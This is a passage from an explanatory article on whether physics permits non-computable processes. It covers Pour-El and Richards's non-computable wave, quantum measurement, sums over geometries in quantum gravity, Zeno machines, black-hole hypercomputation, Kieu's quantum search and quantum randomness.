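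- A way to get each answer from a finite amount of observation, with a known limit on the error. For the biased coin, the answer to question n takes at least about 4ⁿ tosses, so a real experiment could reach only the first few dozen. Noise must not erase the details that carry the answers, as it does in Moore's particle system.

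## Do the equations of known physics have non-computable solutions?

Some equations of known physics have non-computable solutions, but the known examples need either a starting state more precise than any instrument could produce or an idealisation such as particles with no size. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found the most famous example, a wave equation with a computable starting state that leads to a non-computable value. One approach to quantum gravity might also make non-computable predictions, though nobody has shown that it does.

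### Equations that a program can solve

Most laws of physics are differential equations, which specify how fast quantities change. Geroch and Hartle take dx/dt = 5(x² − t²) sin(xt) as a typical example. They suppose a technician can set the starting value of x, wait for a chosen time and measure the new value, all to within any allowed error. The measurable numbers are then the values x reaches at computable times from computable starting values. These are all computable, because a computer can solve the equation numerically.

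The simplest numerical method moves forward in small steps and treats the rate of change as constant during each one. For dx/dt = −x with x = 1 at t = 0, the exact value at t = 1 is 1/e, or about 0.36788. Ten steps of 0.1 give 0.34868, and a thousand steps of 0.001 give 0.36770. A standard formula gives an upper bound on the error, based on the step size and how sharply the right-hand side of the equation varies, so a program can choose steps small enough for any requested precision.

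Geroch and Hartle argue that all measurable numbers specified by familiar theories are computable for this reason. Replacing the 5 in their equation with the non-computable number K would make the results non-computable, but no known law contains such a constant. They extend the argument to fields, such as waves, if the technician has considerable control over the starting state.

The method can fail if the right-hand side varies too sharply. In 1979 Pour-El and Richards constructed an equation with a continuous, computable right-hand side and no computable solution. It has infinitely many solutions from the same starting point, so it does not determine what happens next. If an equation with a continuous, computable right-hand side has only one solution, a program can always compute it.

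### A wave with a non-computable value

The wave equation describes sound in still air, among other things. Let u be the amount by which the air pressure at some place and time exceeds its normal value. In units where sound travels at speed 1, the equation is

∂²u/∂t² = ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z².

Suppose the air starts at rest with excess pressure f(r), where r is the distance from a central point. Sound that reaches the centre at time t started on the sphere of radius t around it. Gustav Kirchhoff's nineteenth-century formula gives u at the centre as the rate of change of the product of t and the average starting pressure on that sphere. That average is f(t), so u at the centre is the rate of change of t × f(t). Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions*, write this as f(t) + t f′(t), where f′ is the slope of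 f.

Because the result depends on the slope, a faint ripple can change it greatly. Adding the ripple 0.001 sin(1000(r − 1)) to the starting pressure changes that pressure by at most 0.001 anywhere. But the ripple's slope at r = 1 is 1, so the pressure at the centre at time 1 changes by 1. The ripple 0.000001 sin(1,000,000(r − 1)) is a thousand times fainter and changes the pressure at the centre by the same amount.

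A computable function can have a non-computable slope. John Myhill constructed the first example in 1971, and a simple version uses the Specker sum from the halting problem. Let a(n) be the number of the nth program that a computer finds to halt in its search. Define g(s) as the sum, over all n, of the ripples sin(2ⁿs)/2ⁿ, each multiplied by 1/2ᵃ⁽ⁿ⁾. If the first three it finds are programs 3, 7 and 2, the sum begins

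g(s) = (1/8) × sin(2s)/2 + (1/128) × sin(4s)/4 + (1/4) × sin(8s)/8 + …

A program can compute g(s) to any precision because the ripples get smaller at a known rate. Those after the tenth add up to less than 0.001. But every ripple sin(2ⁿs)/2ⁿ has slope 1 at s = 0, however small it is. The slope of g there is therefore 1/8 + 1/128 + 1/4 + …, the non-computable total of the Specker sum.

This function becomes a wave if the starting excess pressure at distance r from the centre is g(r − 1), made to fade smoothly to zero away from the sphere r = 1. A program can compute this pressure everywhere. On the sphere, the pressure is zero and its slope is the non-computable total. After one unit of time, the pressure at the centre equals that total.

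Pour-El and Richards built their wave on the same principle. Pour-El and Zhong strengthened the result in *The Wave Equation with Computable Initial Data* (1997). For any closed and bounded region of space and time, they found a computable starting state from which the wave is non-computable in every neighbourhood of every point in the region.

These waves solve the equation only in a generalised sense, which allows creases, such as the corner in a plucked string, where the equation's second derivatives do not exist. If the starting pressure f has a second derivative whose size stays below some bound M, its slope at r = 1 differs from (f(1 + h) − f(1))/h by at most Mh/2. A program can then find the slope to any precision by making h small enough. The program must contain M, which is possible because M is a single number. So a wave that satisfies the equation in the ordinary sense and has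 a computable starting state is computable at every computable place and time.

### Which equations preserve computability?

Pour-El and Richards also found a general test for linear equations, in which adding two starting states adds their results. An operator is a rule that turns one function into another, such as the starting state of a wave into its state one second later. It is bounded if, for some fixed number C, the result is never more than C times as large as the input. Pour-El and Richards (2017) state in *The First Main Theorem and Its Applications* that a linear operator turns every computable input in its domain into a computable result if and only if it is bounded.

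The theorem requires the operator to be closed, a technical condition that all the basic operators of analysis and physics meet. It also requires a list of simple functions, such as sine waves, whose combinations can approximate every input, and a program that computes what the operator does to each function on the list.

A bounded operator preserves computability because a program can find the result to within ε by approximating the input to within ε/C with a combination of functions from the list, then applying the operator to that combination. An unbounded operator gives results of a fixed size for some arbitrarily small inputs. One can add up infinitely many of these inputs, using the halting problem to set their weights, as in the function g.

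A survey by Pour-El, *The Structure of Computability in Analysis and Physical Theory*, contrasts waves with heat. Heat flow smooths out ripples, and the highest temperature in an isolated object never rises, so the operator is bounded with C = 1. If the starting temperatures are computable, so are all later ones. Waves, however, can converge on a point and turn a faint ripple into a large pressure.

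Whether an operator is bounded also depends on how we measure the size of a function. The argument about ripples uses the largest value of the pressure. The energy norm instead adds up, over all of space, the squares of the wave's slopes and of its rate of change. The wave equation conserves this quantity, so under this measure the operator is bounded with C = 1 and wave propagation preserves computability.

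This does not contradict the 1981 theorem, because a program now has to approximate the slopes of the starting state as well as its values. No program can do this for the function g, because the average of its squared slope is half of 1/4³ + 1/4⁷ + 1/4² + …, which is non-computable for the same reason as the original sum. The energy norm also gives less information about the result, since it determines the average pressure over any small region but not the exact pressure at a point.

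Weihrauch and Zhong (1999), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, proved that a single program can compute wave propagation for a family of such measures, known as Sobolev norms. They also proved it for the exact values of the wave, with the loss of one derivative, meaning that a program given the values and slopes of the starting state can compute the values of the later wave but not necessarily its slopes. They published a fuller account in 2002.

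nLab's *computable physics*, an online reference page, reports that they found a similar result for the Schrödinger equation. Quantum evolution is computable when one measures the size of a wave function by adding up its squared magnitude, and it is not computable for the other powers in the same family. The square is the physically relevant one because it gives the probabilities of measurement results. nLab presents Weihrauch and Zhong's work as replacing one definition of computability with another. This is misleading, because the starting pressure in the 1981 example is computable under both definitions. What matters is whether a program also has access to its slopes.

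### Could an instrument register the value?

In 2000 Klaus Weihrauch asked on a mailing list for logicians whether the theorem could be used to design a "wave computer" that computes what a Turing machine cannot (Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*). The obvious design would prepare the exceptional starting pressure, wait one unit of time, and read the solution to the halting problem from the pressure at the centre.

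The experiment fails at the preparation stage, because no accuracy in setting the starting pressure is enough to determine the result. If the technician sets the pressure to within 0.001 everywhere, an unnoticed ripple can change the result by 1, and at any greater accuracy a fainter ripple can do the same. This is worse than chaos, where a sufficiently accurate start still gives an accurate prediction for any chosen number of steps.

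Reading the result is also a problem. A real microphone takes some time τ to respond, so at best it registers the average pressure between time 1 and time 1 + τ. For a microphone at the centre, this average is

((1 + τ) f(1 + τ) − f(1))/τ.

The formula contains no slope, so a program can compute the reading for every computable τ. The readings approach the non-computable value as τ shrinks, but at no computable rate. Suppose program 1 were the thousandth program that the computer found to halt. Its ripple would add ½ to the final pressure, but with the metre as the unit of length, the ripple's wavelength would be about 6 × 10⁻³⁰¹ metres. Only a microphone that responded in a similarly tiny fraction of a unit of time would detect it.

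Real air cannot carry such ripples. A molecule in ordinary air travels about 7 × 10⁻⁸ metres between collisions, and sound of a shorter wavelength does not exist. On the same scale, this limit excludes every ripple from the 27th onwards, leaving only the first 26, whose sum is computable.

In *Computability in Quantum Mechanics*, Myrvold turns this kind of objection into a general principle. Experimenters can set up the conditions of an experiment only approximately, so they can test a numerical prediction only if small changes in the conditions make small changes in the result. Myrvold calls this the principle of regularity, following the physicist Laszlo Tisza. The exceptional wave violates it. So does every linear equation that turns computable starting states into non-computable ones, because Pour-El and Richards's theorem implies that its solution operator is unbounded, and an unbounded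 linear operator is not continuous.

This is a convincing reason to think that the 1981 wave is not a measurable non-computable process, but Myrvold mentions two limits to the argument. First, the theorem covers only linear equations. The solution of a non-linear equation might depend continuously on its starting state even though no program can determine how accurate that state must be. Such an equation could satisfy the principle of regularity and still give non-computable results. The equations of fluid flow and general relativity are both non-linear. Second, researchers may have found only discontinuous examples because those are the easiest to construct.

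Boche and Pohl are more pessimistic about simulation. They prove that no program can determine from a computable starting state whether the value at the centre will be computable. No program can even reliably confirm just one of the two answers. If we multiply the exceptional starting state by a computable number λ, the result is computable if λ is zero and non-computable otherwise, so a program that could confirm computability could also confirm that λ is exactly zero, which is impossible in general. For non-computability, they blur the exceptional starting state by a tiny amount ρ, which makes the result computable unless ρ is exactly zero, so a program that could confirm non-computability could also confirm that ρ is zero.

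They conclude that digital models of some physical systems cannot be trusted, and suggest that analogue computers might do better. But the proof also shows that starting states with computable and non-computable results lie arbitrarily close together. An analogue device that could not set its starting state perfectly would have the same problem as the wave computer.

Boche and Pohl's electrical examples are similar. The current into an ideal capacitor is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage across it, so a computable voltage could drive a non-computable current. They write that even a resistor and a capacitor in series can have a non-computable output, but their own equation for this circuit rules that out. It gives the capacitor voltage as a weighted integral of the input voltage, and a program can compute integrals of computable functions. The current is the input voltage minus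 the capacitor voltage, divided by the resistance, so any resistance, however small, makes the current computable.

### Quantum measurements

Myrvold finds the same pattern in quantum mechanics. If a system's energy operator meets the second condition of Pour-El and Richards's theorem, the system's evolution over time is computable, and so are the average results of measurements whenever they are well defined. He does describe a measurement for which the probability of a result strictly between 0 and 1 is non-computable. But the remaining probability is all on a result of exactly 0, so to estimate the non-computable probability, an experimenter would have to distinguish 0 from every positive result, however small.

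Many quantum measurements can only give certain values, called eigenvalues, such as the energy levels of an atom. Pour-El's survey reports that under mild conditions each eigenvalue is a computable number, but that there may be no single program that lists them all. This is a weaker form of non-computability than a non-computable energy level, because it would rule out only a uniform method for finding every level.

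A more direct conflict comes from the rule, stated in Paul Dirac's textbook, that every observable can in theory be measured. An observable is the mathematical object that represents a measurable quantity. In *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* (1997), Nielsen pointed out that one observable encodes the halting problem. His "halting observable" applies to a system with states 0, 1, 2 and so on, such as a beam of light with that number of photons. It has the value 1 in state x if program x halts on the input x, and 0 if it does not. One would find out whether the program halts by preparing x photons and making a single measurement.

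Nielsen concludes that either the Church-Turing thesis needs revision or some observables cannot be measured even in principle. The conflict remains even if the device is slightly inaccurate, because the two possible results are far apart and repeating the measurement would reveal the right one. Another version rotates a single particle with two spin states by an angle whose binary digits answer the halting problem. Nielsen does not regard that version as physically interesting, because a tiny error in the angle gives wrong answers. He suspects that the thesis is right, and proposes that physicists work out which observables can physically be measured.

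Ozawa, in *Measurability and Computability*, replies that the halting observable can be measured without conflict. In his definition, an observable is measurable if, for any finite list of states and allowed errors, some device gives the correct average for each state on the list, within the allowed error. For the halting observable, such a device can count the photons and look up the answer in a finite table, which always exists because any finite list of yes-or-no questions is computable. Nielsen assumed that a single device would be equally accurate for every x, but Ozawa argues that real instruments are only reliable for a limited range of inputs.

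Ozawa's definition is too permissive for deciding whether nature is computable. As he says, it makes every real number measurable, because it allows a different device for each precision. Geroch and Hartle's definition requires one finite set of instructions that works for every precision. For the halting observable, the corresponding requirement is one set of instructions that works for every x. Nielsen and Ozawa agree that nobody could follow such instructions if the physical Church-Turing thesis is true.

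In any case, counting photons would be practical only for very short programs. A program of 200 binary digits, about 25 characters of text, could have a number as large as 10⁶⁰. That many photons of visible light would carry as much energy as the Sun emits in tens of millions of years.

### A sum over four-dimensional shapes

Geroch and Hartle's own candidate for a non-computable theory is a version of quantum gravity. In ordinary quantum mechanics, one can calculate the probability of an event by adding contributions from all the ways it could happen. Their version applies this to the whole universe by adding contributions from every possible four-dimensional geometry, including geometries with different overall shapes. The average value of a quantity A is

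⟨A⟩ = Σ A(G) exp(−I(G)) / Σ exp(−I(G)),

where both sums run over all closed, finite geometries G, and I(G) is a number, called the action, that determines how much each one counts.

To give this sum a definite meaning, they build each geometry from four-dimensional versions of triangles. A computer would take n corner points and try every way of connecting them. It would discard the combinations that do not form a proper four-dimensional space, then remove duplicates so that each overall shape appears only once. For each remaining shape, it would integrate over all possible edge lengths. The sum of the results is an approximation ⟨A⟩ₙ, and ⟨A⟩ is the limit as n grows, if there is one.

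No program can carry out the step that removes duplicates for every n. Andrei Markov proved in 1958 that no program can always determine whether two four-dimensional shapes are the same. He showed how to turn undecidable questions about algebra, which can encode the halting problem, into questions about four-dimensional shapes. In two dimensions, the problem is easy. For a closed surface made of triangles, a program can calculate the number of corners minus edges plus triangles, which is 2 for a sphere and 0 for the surface of a ring. This number and whether the surface is one-sided or two-sided determine its overall shape.

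Geroch and Hartle give several reasons for caution. The failure of one method doesn't show that the numbers ⟨A⟩ₙ are non-computable, just as being unable to compute M by first finding how long every program runs doesn't show that M is non-computable. Even if the ⟨A⟩ₙ were a non-computable sequence, their limit could be computable. Physicists might also decide to keep the duplicates in the sum or to use only one overall shape. Finally, nobody knows how a technician could measure ⟨A⟩, or whether the correct theory of quantum gravity will involve such a sum.

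In "Computability and Physical Theories", Robert Geroch and James Hartle argue that non-computable predictions would not be a disaster for physics, because they would still be definite and physicists could still test them. But calculating a result to within 10%, then 1%, then 0.1% might take a new idea each time, since no single method would work for every level of precision.

Later work on sums over geometries has mostly avoided the problem. Since the early 1990s, physicists have used computers to study dynamical triangulations, in which the building blocks have fixed edge lengths and the calculation adds up different ways of joining them. They usually fix the overall shape in advance. The computer starts with one arrangement of that shape and makes local changes that cannot alter the overall shape, so it never has to sort shapes into types. Jan Ambjørn and Renate Loll introduced a version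 called causal dynamical triangulations in 1998, which also requires each arrangement to have a consistent direction of time.

Difficulties can remain even when the shape is fixed. Alexander Nabutovsky and Radel Ben-Av pointed out in 1993 that the number of local changes needed to get from one arrangement to another grows, for some four-dimensional shapes, faster than any computable function of the number of building blocks. A simulation of such a shape could miss many arrangements, and nobody could calculate how long to run it to be sure of reaching them. It was not known whether the four-dimensional sphere, the usual choice, has this problem. Researchers ran simulations in the mid-1990s to look for signs of it and found none, although they could only test small numbers of building blocks.

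Geroch and Hartle's sum remains a possible example of a non-computable theory. Nobody has proved that it gives a non-computable number or connected it to an experiment, and its most developed successors leave out the sum over different shapes that made it a candidate.

### Point masses without a speed limit

Newton's theory of gravity can produce non-computable behaviour if it applies to particles with no size. Two of these particles can come arbitrarily close together, so the energy they release has no upper limit. In 1992 Zhihong Xia proved that this energy can send five particles off to infinity in a finite time without any collisions. One particle travels back and forth between two orbiting pairs, making infinitely many trips in that time, each taking less time than the last.

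In 2006 Warren Smith outlined a proof that a system of Newtonian point masses can do something that no Turing machine can simulate. He also argued that the motion becomes computable again under certain more realistic laws that include some effects of relativity. Stannett (2009), in *The computational status of physics*, lists Newtonian models among several idealised systems that suggest hypercomputation may be possible, and notes that whether any of them is physical is debatable.

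The Newtonian models seem hard to realise physically. Two one-kilogram particles falling towards each other from rest would have to come within about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ metres of each other before their relative speed, according to Newton's theory, reached that of light. That distance is far smaller than an atomic nucleus, and no real kilogram of matter is that compact. Xia's particles would need to get even closer, because their speeds grow without limit.

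## Could a machine complete infinitely many steps in a finite time?

A computer could solve the halting problem if it completed infinitely many steps in a finite time, as Xia's particle completes infinitely many trips. It would run a program through every step and report whether the program had stopped. General relativity has solutions in which an observer receives the result of an endless computation after ageing only a few minutes. Quantum effects probably prevent this in practice, although the argument that they do depends partly on unproven conjectures about quantum gravity.

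### Accelerating machines

Suppose a computer takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for its second, an eighth for its third, and so on. These times add up to one second. The computer displays 0 at the start, runs a program, and changes the 0 to a 1 if the program halts. After one second it has taken every step, so if it still displays 0, the program never halts. Hermann Weyl imagined a machine of this kind in 1927. Potgieter (2008), in *Zeno machines and hypercomputation*, calls it a Zeno machine, after the Greek philosopher who argued that a runner must cover half the track, then half of what remains, and so on without end.

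The speed of light is an obstacle. *Supertasks and Spacetime* (O'Connell, 2018) considers a device in which a signal crosses one metre of wire at each step. The device fails at the 29th step, which lasts about two billionths of a second, because light needs more than three billionths to travel a metre. The machine could make its parts smaller as it went along, but the 144th step would be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Physicists expect present theories of space and time to fail at that scale.

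Potgieter's main doubt is that the machine's instructions determine its state at every moment before the second is up, but not at the end of the second. He imagines a Zeno machine that looks for twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. It writes a 0, searches the next hundred numbers, writes a 1 if it finds a pair, and repeats. If there are only finitely many pairs, the display settles on 0. If there are infinitely many, the display never settles, and the instructions do not determine what it shows after one second.

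James Thomson raised the same difficulty in 1954 with a lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely many times in two minutes. He concluded that the task was impossible, but Paul Benacerraf replied that its description was only incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) recounts how John Earman and John Norton completed the description with an ideal ball whose bounces each last half as long as the one before. When the ball comes to rest on a metal plate, the lamp is on if contact with the plate closes the lamp's circuit and off if contact breaks it.

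The search for a halting program avoids this difficulty because its display changes at most once. We only need to assume that the display keeps its last value once it stops changing. Potgieter adopts a similar rule, then uses the diagonal argument to prove that no Zeno machine can solve the halting problem for all Zeno machines. He notes that Paolo Cotogno gave a similar argument in 2003. As with super-Fortran, this result limits what Zeno machines could compute about each other, but they could still determine whether any ordinary program halts.

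### An endless computation in someone's past

In 1990 Itamar Pitowsky pointed out that the computer does not have to speed up if the observer's time slows down. In relativity, the time that passes between two events depends on the path taken between them. O'Connell describes Pitowsky's example of a mathematician in a satellite whose speed gets ever closer to that of light. After τ seconds on Earth, the mathematician has aged 1 − e^(−τ) seconds. Ten seconds on Earth correspond to 0.99995 seconds on the satellite, and all of Earth's future fits into the mathematician's first second. A computer on Earth therefore has unlimited time to run a program and send a signal if the program halts.

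The satellite's acceleration would have to grow without limit, which would destroy it. The mathematician also never learns that a program runs forever, because only a full second of silence would show this, and the mathematician does not survive that long. After 0.99995 seconds of silence, the program might still halt a moment later.

David Malament and Mark Hogarth independently found spacetimes that solve the second problem. A Malament-Hogarth spacetime contains a worldline (an object's path through space and time) that has infinite duration but lies entirely in the past of a single event. A computer following this worldline sends a signal if its program halts, and a signal sent at any moment can reach that event. An observer can get there after ageing a finite amount, and if no signal has arrived by then, the program never halts. The computer's final state doesn't matter, because the observer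 only needs to know whether it sent a signal.

The simplest example is a universe in which time is a loop, so that a computer can go round it forever and still be in the observer's past, but this requires time travel. Another example is anti-de Sitter space, a solution of Einstein's equations with a negative cosmological constant. Light can travel infinitely far out in this space and return in a finite time by the clock of an observer near the centre. If the space has a characteristic length of one light-second, the round trip takes about π seconds. A steadily accelerating computer can run for an infinite time by its own clock during the first half of this period, and its signals return during the second half. But it would need infinite fuel, and the accelerating expansion of our universe suggests a positive cosmological constant.

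### Falling into a rotating black hole

Some black holes also qualify. In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Etesi and Németi propose using a rotating black hole, which has two horizons in Roy Kerr's ideal solution. If the lengths m and a represent its mass and rotation, and a is smaller than m, the horizons are at distances m ± √(m² − a²) on the usual radial scale. Nothing that crosses the outer horizon can return.

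The computer stays outside in a circular orbit while the observer falls in. On a suitable path, the observer reaches the inner horizon in a finite time and by then has received every signal the computer will ever send. For a black hole of ten million solar masses, the fall from one horizon to the other takes a few minutes at most. The computer and the observer are both in free fall, so neither needs fuel. The singularity is a ring, so the observer can miss it. A black hole with no rotation or charge would not work, because the observer would hit the singularity before the late signals arrived.

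The computer and the observer use a code fixed beforehand, and the observer takes a copy of the program. If a signal arrives, the observer can work out roughly when the computer sent it and run the program up to that point to check that it halts. This works for any program the observer chooses, but the observer cannot tell the answer to anyone outside.

Etesi and Németi ask only what classical general relativity permits, and they set aside shortages of resources. A shortage of memory, however, is a fundamental obstacle. A computer with finitely many states eventually halts or repeats itself, so endless time doesn't help unless its memory can keep growing. The Bekenstein bound implies that this growth would require ever more space or energy.

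Another objection is that no Malament-Hogarth spacetime is globally hyperbolic. In a globally hyperbolic spacetime, the complete state of the universe at one moment determines everything before and after it. The event at which the observer learns the answer is not determined in this way, and signals from a singularity could reach it. *The computational status of physics* notes that this violates Penrose's cosmic censorship hypothesis, which holds that such singularities do not occur in nature. Etesi and Németi reply that the agreed code and the observer's check would expose false signals. They expect only finitely many false signals, but nothing in the theory guarantees this.

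Signals also gain energy as they fall towards the inner horizon. The observer receives the computer's whole future in a finite time, so later signals arrive with ever higher frequencies. A computer that transmitted continuously would deliver infinite energy, but the one Etesi and Németi describe sends at most one short message. Other radiation falls in too and distorts space near the horizon. Etesi and Németi cite calculations by Amos Ori for a black hole of ten million solar masses that was disturbed a million years earlier, in which an object crossing the inner horizon would stretch by less than one part in 10⁵⁵.

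The compression of time is harder to overcome. Etesi and Németi quote a quantum limit on clocks, according to which a clock that runs for a time T has an error of at least (T × t_P²)^(1/3), where t_P is the Planck time. They suggest that the observer could use ever more accurate clocks for ever shorter periods, but by this formula no clock can measure an interval shorter than the Planck time. If T is a thousandth of the Planck time, for example, the error is at least a tenth of the Planck time, a hundred times longer than T. Everything the computer does after a certain point reaches the observer within an interval shorter than the Planck time. For a black hole of ten million solar masses rotating at nine-tenths of the maximum rate, that point comes after only about four hours.

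Etesi and Németi concede that their design might fail if time has a smallest unit, and that black holes may not last forever. Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that black holes should slowly evaporate. A black hole of ten million solar masses would last roughly 10⁸⁸ years. If a program halted after that, the observer would wrongly conclude that it never halts.

### A quantum limit on the speed-up

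In April 2026 Borsten and Kim argued that quantum effects limit every scheme of this kind. They define the time advantage, α, as the time that passes for the computer divided by the time that passes for the observer. In flat spacetime, the best strategy is for the observer to accelerate steadily while the computer coasts to the same meeting point. But quantum theory predicts that an accelerating observer finds empty space warm, at a temperature proportional to the acceleration, which is called the Unruh effect.

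If the observer can survive a temperature T for a time τ, the greatest possible time advantage is

α = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(2x), where x = πkTτ/ħ.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. The natural logarithm of α is therefore at most x. Borsten and Kim use units in which k and ħ equal 1, so they write the limit as πTτ.

For an observer who can survive 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the limit allows α to grow by a factor of e up to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ times per second. A computer could run for the present age of the universe while the observer aged less than a trillionth of a second. The necessary acceleration, about 7 × 10²² metres per second squared, would crush any observer long before the heat mattered. At the acceleration of gravity on Earth, α eventually grows by a factor of e about every two years. The computer could run for about 900 million years while an observer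 accelerated at this rate for 40 years.

The limit is far above any practical speed-up, but it is finite for every finite temperature and time. No finite speed-up can make a non-computable question computable.

Other spacetimes have other obstacles. If space closes on itself, an observer can coast round it at nearly the speed of light without accelerating. The Casimir effect, which gives empty space an energy that depends on its size and shape, then limits how fast the observer can travel and survive. In anti-de Sitter space, the computer is the one that accelerates, so its surroundings are always warm and it will eventually meet a particle with enough energy to destroy it. A computer that can survive collisions up to an energy E lasts for a long but finite time, which grows roughly as e^(E/kT). This limits the logarithm of α to about 4Eτ/ħ.

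A black hole could avoid evaporating if it sat in radiation at its own temperature, but this radiation would eventually destroy the computer in the same way, so the computer's running time would again be finite. A single fall can still exceed the limiting rate that Borsten and Kim find elsewhere, because an observer who falls faster takes less time to reach the inner horizon. Their limit then holds only as an average over many falls. This average limit depends on the no-transmission principle, a conjecture by Netta Engelhardt and Gary Horowitz, which implies that nobody can cross the inner horizon and repeat the process in the universe beyond.

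The same conjecture has to exclude black holes with the maximum rotation or charge, which have zero temperature and so would not heat the computer. Borsten and Kim also rely on conjectures about quantum gravity to argue that no conserved charge can keep a black hole from evaporating. The limit is therefore much better supported in flat spacetime than for black holes.

Borsten and Kim assume that the observer and the computer are both large physical objects that fail above some energy. They leave out observers made purely of information, who could be scanned and sent as a beam of light or teleported using quantum entanglement. Such an observer would not age on the way, so α could be infinite. This does not help with the halting problem in flat spacetime, because if the beam went to a distant mirror and back, the computer would still have run only for the finite duration of the round trip.

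A more important gap is that Borsten and Kim's estimate of the computer's lifetime assumes that one violent collision destroys it. A computer with unlimited memory has to grow, and as it grows it might keep spare copies of its data and repair itself, as Gács's cellular automaton does. Borsten and Kim do not estimate how long such a computer could last. They consider ways to pack unlimited memory into a fixed region, such as using many new kinds of particle, and argue that quantum gravity prevents these too.

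### Kieu's quantum search

Tien Kieu proposed in 2001 that a quantum system could search infinitely many possibilities in a finite time without checking them one by one. He applied the idea to Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no program can do this for every equation. A method that did would also solve the halting problem.

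Kieu (2018), in *Quantum Algorithm for Hilbert's Tenth Problem*, turns each equation into a quantum system whose lowest energy is 0 exactly when the equation has a solution. For the equation x² = 7y + 3, the system could be two beams of light with x and y photons, arranged so that its energy is (x² − 7y − 3)². This equation has no solution, and the lowest energy is 1, for example at x = 3 and y = 1. Those numbers do solve x² = 7y + 2, so the lowest energy for that equation is 0. An experimenter would put the system in its lowest-energy state, count the photons and check whether the numbers solve the equation. If they don't, the equation has no solution.

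To reach that state, the experimenter starts with a different system whose lowest-energy state is easy to prepare, and gradually changes it into the desired one. A theorem of quantum mechanics guarantees that the system very probably stays in its lowest-energy state if the change is slow enough. How slow the change must be depends on the gap between the lowest energy and the next one during the change.

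Kieu argues that the time needed is always finite, but he accepts that the experimenter may not know it in advance. No program could calculate this time for every equation, since another program could then simulate the process and solve Hilbert's tenth problem. The process is like a Specker sequence in this respect. An experimenter who measures an energy of 1 needs some other way to tell whether this is the lowest energy or the change was too fast.

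One of Kieu's tests compares the measured results with a computer simulation that includes only finitely many states. The experimenter adds states to the simulation until the two agree. But suppose the only solution is a pair of hundred-digit numbers. If the system is changed too fast, it will almost never be found in the state that represents this solution, so a simulation that leaves that state out can still match the measurements.

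Kieu also proposed identifying the lowest-energy state by how often it appears. In *Reply to Andrew Hodges*, he acknowledges that Warren Smith found a counterexample to a condition Kieu had given for this test, but says he has since proved the test valid. *Quantum adiabatic algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem* gives a proof for systems with two states and argues that it extends to systems with infinitely many, the case that matters. In *The quantum algorithm of Kieu does not solve the Hilbert's tenth problem*, Tsirelson argues that Kieu's original method fails no matter which system the experimenter starts with.

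Andrew Hodges and others object that the method needs infinite precision. Suppose the apparatus for x² = 7y + 3 uses 7.000001 instead of 7. At x = 2,648 and y = 1,001,700, the energy should be 1, but the error reduces it to about 0.000003. The apparatus then has a state with almost no energy although the equation has no solution. Reducing the error only moves the problem to larger numbers, which the search must also cover. Kieu treats precision as a question about building the device, separate from whether the algorithm is correct, but no one could answer these questions with a device that needs infinite precision.

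## Is quantum randomness non-computable, and have experiments shown it?

Kieu hoped to use quantum measurements to answer questions of his choosing. The results of quantum measurements may also be non-computable without helping to answer any question. If the results are truly random, an endless record of them is non-computable with probability one. Cristian Calude, Karl Svozil, Alastair Abbott and colleagues argue that for some measurements the record is non-computable with certainty. Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues (2023) reported in *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?* that an experiment had shown this. But the argument depends on an assumption that is easy to reject, and the experimental results look like the effect of an imperfect device.

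### Endless coin tosses

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. All the programs that print endless sequences of 0s and 1s can be put in a numbered list. The chance that the first 11 tosses match the output of program 1 is 1/2¹¹, the chance that the first 12 match program 2 is 1/2¹², and so on. These chances add up to 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. A computable sequence of tosses would have to match some program at every toss, so the probability of getting one is at most 1/1,024. Starting with 21 tosses instead of 11 lowers this limit to about one in a million, and starting with more can make it as small as we like, so the probability is zero.

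The same reasoning shows that the record is bi-immune with probability one, meaning no program can give infinitely many of its entries without error. Any one program that tries has probability zero of being right every time, and there are only countably many programs. The coin doesn't have to be fair, as long as the chance of each result stays above some fixed positive minimum.

Probability one is slightly weaker than certainty. A fair coin could land heads forever, and that record would be computable. The argument also assumes that the tosses are random. If a hidden program generated every result, the record would be computable however random it looked. Standard quantum mechanics gives only the probabilities of measurement results, and physicists usually take the results to be random.

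Even then, this is an unusual kind of non-computability. Two technicians who follow the same instructions get different records, so the experiment does not yield a measurable number in Geroch and Hartle's sense. Only the history of results is non-computable, since the law that gives each result a probability of ½ is computable. Szudzik models a noisy detector that can read 0 or 1 at every step, whatever it read before. A program can list all the detector's possible histories up to any chosen time, although almost all of the infinite histories are non-computable.

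### Why random answers give no computing power

In one possible history of Szudzik's detector, the nth reading is 1 exactly when program n halts, so the full sequence of readings would be a solution to the halting problem. Szudzik points out that nobody could rely on the detector to produce this sequence, since at each step it could just as well have given the other reading.

Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that if a computer with access to fair coin tosses has a positive probability of producing a particular endless sequence, then an ordinary program can produce that sequence without coin tosses.

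To see why, suppose a coin-tossing computer can answer every case of the halting problem with a probability greater than ½ of being correct. An ordinary program can take one question and simulate the computer for all eight possible results of three tosses, then for all 16 results of four tosses, and so on. If five of the eight three-toss results lead to the answer "yes", then "yes" has a probability of at least 5/8 and must be correct. The correct answer's share of the results always passes ½ eventually, and the program can then stop and give that answer. No program can solve the halting problem, so the coin-tossing computer cannot exist.

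The result also holds for lower success rates. If the computer had only a one-in-a-million chance of getting the whole endless list right, there would still be some finite run of tosses after which its chance was more than ½. Some ordinary program therefore produces the list by storing that run and simulating only what happens after it, even if nobody knows which program it is.

The theorem applies only to coins whose bias is computable, so it does not cover Ord and Kieu's coin, whose bias encodes the halting problem. For ordinary quantum randomness, the theorem implies that a random process could refute the bold physical Church-Turing thesis without refuting the modest one.

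### Measurements with no pre-existing result

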